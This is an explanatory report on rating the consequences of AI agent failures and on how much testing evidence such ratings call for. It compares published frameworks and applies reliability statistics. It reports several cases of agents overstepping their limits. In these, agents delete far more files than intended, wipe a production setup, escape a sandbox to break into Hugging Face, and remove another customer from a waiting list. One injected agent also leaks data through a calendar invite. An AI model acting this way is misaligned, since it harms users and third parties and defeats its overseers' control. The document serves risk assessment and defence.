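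According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer told the agent to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 jobs went well. In the last, the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location on the computer. While clearing out the old environment, the agent followed the junctions into the developer's working files. It deleted about 55,550 files but should have deleted only about 7,300 of them.

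The junctions put the live project within the agent's reach, though anyone rating that job by its description would have called it minor because it concerned a disposable copy. The agent could also reach the project's version history, which would normally have made the deletion reversible. InternetUA reports that git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup. On the working scale, the permanent loss of one project's files is moderate. A backup should lower a rating only if the agent cannot delete it.

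Backups can't undo a disclosure once an outsider has a copy of a file, so even files that the agent can only read may deserve a high rating.

**Credentials.** An agent can misuse a credential or reveal it to someone else. Either way, the harm can extend to everything the credential gives access to, whatever its owner created it for, as PocketOS found.

In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) rates the actions of agents that have fallen for prompt injection from L0, for no harmful effect, to L6, for a chain of increasingly harmful actions. Irreversibly deleting the user's own data is L3, affecting another party is L4, and giving someone new access is L5. The order makes sense because a person with lasting access can delete or leak things later. But the scale doesn't account for how much harm an action does. An agent tricked into giving someone access to a lunch menu would rank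 above one tricked into deleting its user's only archive, so the scale can't replace a judgement about what the access is worth.

Some credentials give access to others. A key to a password store is as dangerous as the most powerful password inside, and an attacker who controls an account that can create new accounts may keep access through them after the original key stops working. Cancelling a key prevents its further use but doesn't recover data that has already been copied.

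**Payments.** The agent may pay the wrong amount, pay twice or pay a fraudster. Whether the money can be recovered depends mostly on the recipient. A regular supplier who is paid twice can deduct the extra from the next invoice, but a fraudster will probably empty the account before anyone asks for the money back. Wrongly changing a supplier's saved bank details is worse than misdirecting one payment, because all later payments to that supplier will also go to the wrong account. An agent that can edit those details should get a higher rating even if it cannot send money itself.

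**Infrastructure.** An agent that manages servers can do harm by deleting them or by changing a setting. One wrong network rule may open a private database to the internet, and an automated system may copy a bad configuration to every machine within minutes. Deletion becomes irreversible when the backups share an account with the live system. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* mentions a case earlier in 2026 in which people blamed Claude for deleting a developer's production setup, including 2.5 years of records. Restoration time also matters, and the only reliable way to measure it is to practice restoring the system.

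### Rating the four agents

These ratings apply to the company described above and to the stated reach.

| Agent | Worst credible result | Rating | A change in reach | New rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents assistant | An employee relies on a wrong answer about internal rules | Minor | It gains a way to send text outside the company | Serious |
| Coding agent | The source code leaks | Moderate | A production database key lies in a file it can read | Severe |
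| Payments agent | A whole day's payments go to the wrong accounts | Serious | It can draw on the main company account | Severe |
| Infrastructure agent | The live database and its backups disappear | Severe | It loses access to the backups and to network settings | Serious |

The documents assistant searches internal files, including personal records of the company's 400 employees. It can open only what the person asking can already open, and its answers appear only on that person's screen. If it gains a way to send data outside the company, hidden instructions in a document could make it send those records to an attacker.

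Email is the most obvious way for an agent to send information out, but other tools can do it too. Owiredu-Ashley examined a test in which a defence removed the email tool from an agent running GPT-4o mini. The benchmark's recorded rate of successful attacks fell from 40% to zero. In one run, however, the agent invited the attacker's address to a calendar event and put the information in the event. The benchmark counted this attack as blocked because it was checking for an email. An assistant that fetches web pages can also send information out, since the address it requests can contain text.

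The coding agent can run any program on its machine through a shell, and it has a copy of the repository that holds the company's code. The main repository is on a server that accepts the agent's changes only after someone else approves them, so the agent can destroy a few hours of work at most. It could also leak the code, because its machine is connected to the internet. If someone leaves a production database key in a configuration file, the agent can delete or copy the company's live data, and its rating rises to severe.

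The payments agent makes 500 supplier payments a day, averaging $1,500. Every morning the firm moves that day's $750,000 into a separate account, and staff check the payments the next day. Even if the agent sends all of it to the wrong people, the loss stays below $2 million. If it had access to the main account, which holds $5 million, the agent could lose more in a single payment than it normally handles in a week.

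The infrastructure agent's rating is the hardest to lower. If the company moved its backups to an account the agent cannot reach and showed that it could restore everything in six hours, deleting the database would interrupt service for most customers for part of a day, which is serious. But the agent could still expose the records of 50,000 customers by changing a network rule, so its overall rating would remain severe until an enforced limit prevented that too.

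### Two published methods

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) comes close to a consequence rating. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, the systems it reaches, its blast radius, the reversibility of its actions, the sensitivity of its data and the ways data can leave. A single 3 puts the agent in Tier 3, the highest tier, by the same reasoning as letting the worst column decide. In the paper's example, a decision support system averages only 1.42 but belongs in Tier 3 because it works with regulated data.

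The published rules make the average score redundant. Tier 1 requires a score of 1 on every dimension, and any 3 puts an agent in Tier 3, so every other agent is in Tier 2, whatever its average. None of the seven sample agents is in Tier 1, and four are in Tier 3. Tier 3 includes both the decision support system and physical agents such as surgical robots, so an owner cannot tell from the tier alone which of the two needs much stronger evidence.

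The payments example also shows how much a rating depends on the person scoring. The rubric gives "full transaction execution authority" a 3. Yet Liu and colleagues give their sample transaction agent, a type they describe as executing purchases and payments, a 1 for authority to act and a 1 for reversibility ("fully reversible"). It ends up in Tier 2. By the rubric's wording, the agent that sends 500 payments a day belongs in Tier 3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and say Tier 2 is arguably the minimum for any customer-facing transaction agent. Owners can make scoring less subjective by recording the fact behind each score, such as the most money that could leave the account before the next check.

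ARC also mixes consequences with supervision. An agent with full autonomy goes into Tier 3 even if it only reads public weather data. That may be reasonable for a general governance review, but an owner who sees only the tier cannot tell whether to cut the agent's access or watch it more closely.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, deal with supervision separately. Their framework, developed at ExxonMobil, has five Autonomous Capability Levels, C1 to C5, for what a system can do, and five Allowed Autonomy Levels for what an organisation permits:

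| Allowed level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Carry out a bounded task when called | Carry out the work, calling the agent as a tool |
| A2 | Give advice | Decide and act |
| A3 | Carry out several steps under supervision | Supervise, approve or reverse actions |
| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints | Set the goal and constraints, and handle exceptions |
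| A5 | Run operations within a policy | Set the policy |

Reviewers first assess the capability level, which sets the highest permission they may consider. They then choose a permission within that limit whose risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the application. At A3, an action needs human approval, a way to reverse it or another way to limit the harm. A coding agent may commit changes to a repository under this rule because someone can undo them, but commands to a chemical process need much more caution.

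ExxonMobil keeps two deployed systems one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out the whole job, which makes it C4, but it runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Its component agents are only C3, so rating them one at a time would have understated what the system can do. The other system helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is C3 but may only give advice, because a mistake could affect people's safety and a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

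The documents assistant has a minor rating because it answers questions about office rules. If engineers used it to choose equipment for a well, a wrong answer could contribute to a severe result, even though the assistant is read-only. The engineers' review would make a severe result less likely.

An organisation sets an agent's allowed autonomy level in response to risk, so it must first rate the consequences of failure. Zheng and colleagues leave that rating to the organisation's existing risk questionnaire. The level also describes what the agent is permitted to do, which may differ from what its access lets it do. If a payments agent is permitted only to prepare payments but still holds a credential that can send them, the limit does not reduce the company's worst possible loss. Removing the credential would reduce it.

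### Allowing for access the agent obtains

During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained far more access than the company had given them. OpenAI had placed them in an isolated environment with controlled access to software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the public internet, used credentials that other people had accidentally exposed, and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They also gained access to parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

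A list of the access granted to OpenAI's agents would have included nothing beyond the test environment. Most of the harm at Hugging Face happened between 11 and 13 July. The agents started by running code on one machine there and gained administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until 20 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's monitoring as inadequate, and OpenAI acknowledges that some earlier signals could have led to a faster response.

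The conditions were unusual. OpenAI had turned off safeguards it uses in its products, and most of the activity came from a research prototype the company never intended to release. The agents were working on hacking problems, some possibly unsolvable, and many had far more time to reason than customers' agents get. An agent that sorts invoices is much less likely to behave this way, but a consequence rating doesn't depend on likelihood. OpenAI also advises organisations to assume that models may find unknown vulnerabilities and use them to gain more access.

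Taken to its extreme, that advice would make ratings useless. If any agent might break into anything, every agent would be rated severe, and the documents assistant would need as much evidence as the infrastructure agent. An owner can avoid this by writing down two ratings, one for what the agent can reach now and one for what it could reach if the nearest barrier failed. If the second is higher, it should determine how much evidence the owner needs, unless there is good evidence that the barrier holds against a model at least as capable, or a second, independent barrier stands behind it. OpenAI likewise recommends overlapping, independent controls and warns against assuming that any single one is fully robust.

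The documents assistant's nearest barrier is the permission check in the company's search service. If that check failed, an employee might see colleagues' salaries, but the records would stay inside the company. The assistant also has no shell it could use to attack anything else. Its second rating is still minor, or perhaps moderate if the company holds very sensitive files.

The coding agent can run any program, so the second rating matters much more. If it works in a sandbox on a developer's laptop and the sandbox fails, it could get the developer's saved credentials and access to production, which is severe. The company could instead run the sandbox on a separate machine that holds no other data or credentials and cannot connect to internal systems. An agent that broke out would then gain little inside the company. It could still attack other organisations over the internet, as OpenAI's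 agents did, so the company would also need to restrict outgoing connections with a control that the agent could not change from that machine.

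## What existing proposals for AI agents require

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed several ways to sort AI systems by risk. Their proposals differ on what should put a system in a high tier and what its owner must then do. Most call for controls, such as narrower permissions or human approval. Few specify how good the evidence for those controls has to be, and those few take little account of what an agent can reach.

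### Low-risk tasks only, for now

The most cautious advice comes from six cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced their joint guidance on 1 May. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also advises them to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since dropping the task may be safer.

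The agencies present this advice as temporary. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

The agencies ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but do not define "low-risk". They say a person should approve any action where an error would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. Where several agents work together, the agencies suggest that other agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approves high-stakes ones. Approval by other agents is a weaker check if they all run the same model, because they may make the same mistake.

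The guidance limits agents to low-risk tasks but also sets rules for high-stakes actions, probably because many organisations already use agents for riskier work. The agencies note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

Taken literally, the limit would rule out the payments and infrastructure agents. It would probably rule out the documents assistant too, because the files it searches include the personal records of 400 employees. The limit is a sensible default for an owner who knows little about an agent, but it applies equally to an owner with a great deal of evidence.

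Limiting an agent's tasks also works only if the agent stays within them. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an incident in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to achieve what its user had asked for. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, the agent could not undo it, and few people would have expected a task involving a waiting list to harm someone else.

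The joint guidance deals with access more convincingly. In one of its scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and gains all of the agent's access, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions carry a trusted agent's identity. A review of the minor tool alone would have missed this risk.

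The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend attacking the agent in a sandbox, testing it with different tools and degrees of autonomy, and regularly checking whether it can get around its guardrails, monitors and approval steps. They consider these evasion tests particularly important for sensitive or high-impact systems, but don't specify how much more testing such systems need. They also warn that existing evaluations may give different results after small changes in wording and capture real conditions only partly, which makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible".

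They recommend deploying agents in phases, widening access and autonomy as evaluations allow and withdrawing them after failures. The Australian agency gives similar advice for cyber defence, where it wants autonomy to increase only as confidence and assurance measures mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. The principle is right, but the guidance sets no threshold for expanding access. An operator who has run a read-only agent for three months without trouble cannot tell from it whether that record justifies giving the agent write access.

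### Singapore's factors and checkpoints

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is more permissive. IMDA revised it in May 2026 after hearing from more than 60 companies. Under the framework, an organisation first assesses how bad a failure would be and how likely it is.

The factors that affect impact are similar to those in a consequence rating. They include how much error the business can tolerate, whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can write as well as read, and how easily someone can reverse its actions. The factors that affect likelihood include the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task. Access to external systems is on both lists because it can let an agent leak data and pick up malicious instructions.

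IMDA treats autonomy as a factor in how likely harm is. This avoids the problem with TrustX ARC, which puts every fully autonomous agent in its top tier, even one whose actions are harmless. But IMDA leaves each organisation to combine the factors into tiers, and offers company case studies as models.

Dayos, a business automation company, scored every type of internal IT request by the severity of a mistake, its reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets and requests for access, went into the lowest tier. The agent handles these once the user confirms its proposal, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between two systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include production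 deployments and changes to security settings.

The scheme is clear and practical, but its lowest tier overrates reversibility. Dayos classes every action in that tier as fully reversible, including granting access, even though withdrawing access doesn't recover data that someone has already copied. If an impostor asks for a password reset, the impostor is also the user who confirms the agent's proposal, so the confirmation gives no protection. The rating is safe only if a separate system verifies the requester's identity.

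Once an organisation has chosen a use for an agent, IMDA wants human approval at significant checkpoints. These include irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions and payments, and unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. IMDA also warns that approvers get tired and come to trust the system too much. It suggests measuring how often they reject requests and how quickly they respond, because very few rejections or very fast responses may mean they aren't checking the requests properly.

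If a clerk spent 30 seconds on each of the payments agent's 500 daily payments, approving them would take more than four hours a day. The company would probably require approval only for payments above a certain amount, and the smaller ones would depend on other safeguards.

By default, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. Approval to run a shell command is permanent for a given project or command, even though a command can do far more damage than an edit. Tencent partly compensates by monitoring for suspicious commands and requiring fresh approval for them.

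IMDA gives sound advice on testing. It tells organisations to check whether the agent completes tasks, follows policy, calls the right tools and handles errors. It also tells them to examine whole sequences of actions rather than just final answers, use realistic environments, and repeat tests on varied data to find rare behaviour. The advice is the same for a documents assistant as for an infrastructure agent.

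Some of the case studies contain better guidance than the general text. One covers an internal assistant, much like the documents assistant, at the property company City Developments Limited. Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, tested it by logging in as seven users with different permissions and asking increasingly indirect questions about information those users were not allowed to see. For example, a user limited to property data might ask about a hotel's revenue. The testers compared the answers with those given to authorised users, which could reveal a leak even when no single answer looked wrong. The documents assistant's minor rating depends on its permission check, so its owner should want a similar test.

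The drug company MSD comes closest to matching evidence to tiers. It sorts agents into five levels of agency, considering their permissions, data and human oversight. Agents at the lower levels go through a light review, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels need an architecture review and, where appropriate, testing. For the highest levels, MSD also wants software that enforces its policies while the agent runs. The case study does not specify what the tests must show.

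GovTech, which develops digital services for Singapore's government, introduced coding agents in phases. At first, only its own staff could use them, and only on less sensitive systems and without connections to outside tool servers. Before allowing such connections, it set up central logging and had testers attack the new controls, so that it had evidence about the safeguards before relying on them.

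### Evidence that grows with the decision's consequences

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a clearer rule for deciding how much evidence an AI model needs. Its 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, is for companies that use AI to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The framework takes its main ideas from an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. Its reasoning also applies to AI agents, though it was not written for them.

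The amount of evidence required depends on "model risk", which combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the AI's output contributes to a decision compared with other evidence, and decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do. The company rates them independently, and a higher rating on either increases the model risk.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, although some turned out to be at low risk. For a new trial, the company wants an AI model to predict each person's risk from lab results and other characteristics, so that low-risk participants can go home.

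1. The question is which participants do not need to stay in hospital.
2. The model's role is to sort participants into low-risk and high-risk groups, and nothing else will inform the decision.
3. Its influence is therefore high. The decision consequence is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home might have a life-threatening reaction without proper treatment. Together, these make the model risk high.
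4. The company must plan how it will show that the model is good enough for this role. FDA may ask for full details of the model, its data and its evaluation, and expects stricter performance criteria than for a low-risk model.

The remaining three steps are to carry out the plan, document the results and decide whether the model is adequate.

The FDA sets no numerical criteria, and the company could easily choose the wrong measure. Suppose 20 of 1,000 participants would have a dangerous reaction. A model that labelled everyone low-risk would be right 98% of the time, yet all 20 would be sent home. The company needs to limit the share of dangerous cases that the model misses. Even if the model caught 95% of them, one of the 20 would still be sent home, on average.

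In FDA's other example, an AI system checks the fill level in every vial of Drug B. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from every batch before releasing it. That independent check makes the model's influence low and its overall risk medium.

A company can therefore reduce the evidence required by adding an independent check, but the check does not lower the rating of the consequences. Rating influence and consequences separately is also useful for agents. A payments agent that sends money on its own has high influence. It has less if a clerk compares each payment with the original order and the supplier's known bank details. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary reduces its influence much less, because the summary may repeat the agent's error.

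The FDA recommends considering both the probability and the severity of harm when rating consequences, so a rare disaster might receive a lower rating than it would under a worst-case approach.

The more serious limitation for agents is that the assessment starts from the role the company describes. FDA's draft excludes cybersecurity risks, and a model that only produces predictions can do little beyond its role anyway. But an agent can do anything its credentials allow, so an assessment of the role PocketOS gave its coding agent would have missed its access to the production database. Likewise, the clerk's check lowers the payments agent's influence only if the agent cannot send money without that check.

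The guidance still appears to be a draft. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a software vendor's guide updated in October, describes it as nonbinding and not for implementation. It is hard to predict when the FDA will finalize it. Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) reports that the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer have both left. The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, told Bilodeau it was now unclear who was leading AI work across the FDA.

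### Two research proposals

The Trustworthy Agent Development Lifecycle, which *Trustworthy Agentic AI* introduces, sorts agents into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure:

| Tier | Consequence | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Irreversible harm | Healthcare, critical infrastructure, legal systems |
| High | Significant but recoverable | Code deployment, HR, managing financial accounts |
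| Moderate | Limited | Writing content, research assistance, scheduling |
| Low | Easy to verify | Finding information, drafting for human review |

The framework divides an agent's lifecycle into six phases: specification, design, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Each phase has its own expected evidence and a risk-based decision gate. Spreading evidence across the lifecycle is a good idea because problems such as overly broad permissions are better found well before launch. But the framework is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested whether using it makes agents safer.

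The tiers also conflict with their own examples. Failures in deploying code and managing financial accounts are supposed to be recoverable, but deleted backups and payments to fraudsters often can't be recovered. The consequences of failure are a better guide than the examples, which describe an agent's job but not what it can access.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the quality of evidence. Its model gives a released version of an agent zero to seven "stripes". Assessors rate the agent from 0 to 3 on each of 40 capabilities, such as keeping runs within limits, controlling consequential actions and protecting secrets. They separately record how strong the evidence is for each capability.

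The evidence scale runs from documentation (E1) to independent testing (E5b). Showing that an agent asks before deleting anything is stronger evidence than writing that it does. The assessors combine the ratings into a score that gives more weight to more serious capabilities, and every 12.5 points can earn one stripe. The agent must also meet minimum requirements, which a high score elsewhere cannot offset. It can earn the first two stripes with documentation and code, but from the third stripe up, it must have shown its safety behaviour in actual runs.

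Naik and colleagues applied the model to 30 public agent projects, with language models judging each project from its code and documentation alone. Without evidence from runs, no project could earn more than two stripes. Seventeen earned one and one earned two. The other 12 received no definite level, because the judges had not seen the necessary files. Recording such cases as undetermined is better than treating missing evidence as a failure or a pass.

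When the judges reassessed the same evidence, 27 of the 30 projects got the same result, compared with only 11 of 22 when they saw a different selection of evidence. The selection can therefore greatly affect the result, so an owner who wants approval should not choose the evidence.

Naik and colleagues revised their rules after seeing the first results, and they describe the levels as not yet validated. A stripe count is therefore a poor basis for accepting a deployment. Even a validated count would not be enough, because the model does not link the number of stripes to the harm an agent could do. A release would have the same number of stripes in an isolated sandbox as on a server with production credentials. The evidence scale is the part of the model most worth reusing.

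### Tiers based on use or capability

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, classifies AI systems mainly by their use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk ones, including recruitment, credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure. Some other systems only have to meet transparency rules, and most face few or no specific requirements.

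The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must also test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. The Act does not divide high-risk systems into further tiers. For most listed high-risk uses, providers assess their own compliance.

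The Act's requirements take effect in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The original text set 2 August 2026 as the date for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Companies should check which dates are in force before planning around them.

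A list of uses leaves out most of what an agent can touch. Neither an agent that manages a car rental company's servers nor one that pays suppliers appears to fall under any listed use, although the first could stop the whole business. Giving either agent broader credentials would not change its legal category.

But the Act covers harms that an assessment of access would miss. If managers began using the documents assistant to evaluate employees for promotion, it would enter a high-risk category even though its access had not changed. It might then treat some groups of employees unfairly, without any deletion, leak or payment that would alert anyone. The Act also exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This exemption resembles FDA's rating of influence, but it does not cover systems that profile people.

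The leading AI developers instead sort models by capability. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. An internal advisory group reviews staff reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has comparable "critical capability levels".

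These frameworks address far larger disasters than most agent owners need to consider, so a model could pass every test in one and still delete its user's only archive. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. On the working scale for consequences, severe losses start at $2 million.

A capability tier also describes the model, so all four example agents would have the same tier if they ran the same model. The tier helps an owner judge how far an agent might get beyond its permissions. Before OpenAI's test agents escaped in July 2026, for example, a high rating for hacking ability would have given good reason to doubt that one barrier was enough. Owners should therefore check the model's cybersecurity rating when they estimate an agent's reach, and again whenever they change models.

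### The missing link between access and evidence

| Proposal | What sets the tier | What a higher tier requires | Whether it grades evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Risk and sensitivity of the task; impact and reversibility of actions | Human approval, isolation and narrow permissions; for now, no agent beyond low-risk tasks | No. They call for extra attention to high-impact systems but set no amounts |
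| IMDA | Access, reversibility, autonomy and other factors, with no fixed tiers | Checkpoints, monitoring and system-level limits | No. The testing advice is the same for all agents |
| FDA | Model influence and decision consequence | Stricter performance criteria and more detail | Yes, in proportion to risk, but without figures |
| *Trustworthy Agentic AI* | Likely consequences of failure | Safeguards and decision gates suited to the risk | Partly. Each phase has expected evidence |
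| Naik and colleagues | Demonstrated capabilities of a release | Evidence from actual runs above two stripes | Yes, from documentation to independent testing, but without regard to consequences |
| EU AI Act | Use | Risk management, testing, documentation and oversight | Only between high-risk systems and the rest |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Dangerous capabilities of the model | Safeguards before release or during development | Partly. Staff must show that safeguards are sufficient |

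The proposals that focus most on access give the least guidance on how much evidence is enough. The FDA links evidence to consequences but relies on a description of the model's role, while Naik and colleagues rank evidence without considering where the agent will run. ExxonMobil's allowed autonomy levels limit what an agent may do, but an organisation still has to decide what evidence justifies each level.

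The gap matters most for the infrastructure agent. Its owner could follow all the advice on approval, isolation and monitoring and still have to decide whether the agent needs 100 test runs without a wrongful deletion, or 100,000, before it can manage live servers.

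## How much confidence testing can give

An infrastructure agent that makes 20 changes a day makes 7,300 a year. If its owner tests it on 100 changes and sees no wrongful deletion, the agent could still delete something wrongly in up to 3% of its changes, or about 220 times a year. After 100,000 clean tests, the limit falls to one wrongful deletion every four or five years. Both limits come from a statistical formula called the rule of three. An owner can use it to work out how many tests are needed, but it assumes that the tests resemble the agent's real work, and they often don't.

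### The rule of three

If an agent has the same chance p of failing on every trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. This chance drops to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. So if the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

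A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing at most one failure in n trials is about e^(−pn) × (1 + pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 4.74. The owner then needs nearly 60% more trials than with no failures to support the same claim.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
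| 10⁻² (1 in 100) | 300 | 475 |
| 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | 30,000 | 47,500 |
| 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) | 300,000 | 475,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) | 3 million | 4.75 million |

Medical researchers use the same rule for rare side effects. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain that even if none of n patients had a severe reaction to a drug, three of the next n might well have one. Likewise, after an agent has run for a year without a failure, its owner can rule out more than about three failures in the next year, but not three or fewer, however many tasks the agent handles each year.

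The last column assumes that the owner fixed the number of trials in advance. Suppose an owner plans 300 trials to rule out a 1% failure rate, sees one failure and carries on to 475. An agent that really fails 1% of the time can now pass with either no failures in 300 trials or one failure in 475, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.5%. If the owner rewrites the agent's prompt after the failure, the count has to restart from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different agent.

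### The payments agent

The payments agent makes 500 payments a day, or 182,500 a year if it works every day. If its owner could tolerate one large wrongful payment in ten years, the acceptable rate would be one in 1,825,000 payments, or about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 5.5 million clean trials, which is as many payments as the agent makes in 30 years.

Suppose an enforced cap makes every possible loss small and recoverable, so the owner can tolerate 50 wrongful payments a year, or one in every 3,650 payments. About 11,000 clean trials are then enough, and the agent makes that many payments in 22 days. The cap reduces the number of trials needed by a factor of 500 without any improvement in the model, though the owner also needs evidence that the cap holds.

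Even an agent that misdirected only ten payments a year, a fifth of the owner's limit, would have a 45% chance of failing at least once in the smaller test of 11,000 trials. An owner who expects such a failure should plan from the start for about 17,300 trials and allow one failure.

These figures depend on several assumptions. The test payments must be a random sample of the payments the agent will handle, and the trials must be independent. The model, prompt and tools must stay as they were in the test. Whoever marks the results must notice every wrongful payment. The agent must not face invoices designed to deceive it, and it must behave in the test as it would at work.

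### Why testing alone runs out

Two papers from 1993 set out the classic case against relying on tests to show very high reliability. In one of them, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They calculate that, for an observer with no prior opinion about the program, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%.

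Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times longer. As in Bishop's model, the faults that cause the most frequent failures appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't seems to be another long run without failures.

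Butler and Finelli show in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing can still take too long even with many copies running at once. If a flight system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure, and a single failure is too few for a good estimate.

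Combining two moderately reliable systems instead, such as a payments agent and a checking agent, may help less than their separate failure rates suggest. Multiplying those rates assumes that the systems fail independently, just as it does for the reactor's relief valve and shutdown, and experiments with separately written programs found much less benefit than independence would give. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult and the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

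The case against testing is weaker for systems that act slowly. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to the same standard if each input took a tenth of a second to test. Testing would take 1.14 million years for software that receives ten inputs a second in use, but only 1.3 years for software that receives one a day. They warn that slower systems usually need longer for each test, and that someone must also check the answers.

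The payments agent is slow, making about one payment every three minutes. If each trial took a minute, 5.5 million trials would take more than ten years on one copy but only 38 days on 100 copies, which would be expensive but possible.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but found that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the method of judging the results are trustworthy. They also rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all meaningful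 cases.

Regulators have sometimes limited how much reliability can be claimed for software. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s did not let anyone assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4 but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

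### Adding other evidence to the tests

Owners usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics represents this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. In the model that Littlewood and Strigini use, two numbers, a and b, describe the prior. After t₀ clean hours, the chance of surviving another t hours is

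((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

When a = 1, the prior counts as b hours of clean running before the test, and the median time to the next failure is b + t₀. If the system needs a median of a million hours and the test lasts 1,000, b must be 999,000, so nearly all the confidence has to exist before the test begins. Similarly, if a claim about payments needs 5.5 million clean trials to support it and the owner has run only 11,000, the prior evidence must be worth almost 5.5 million trials.

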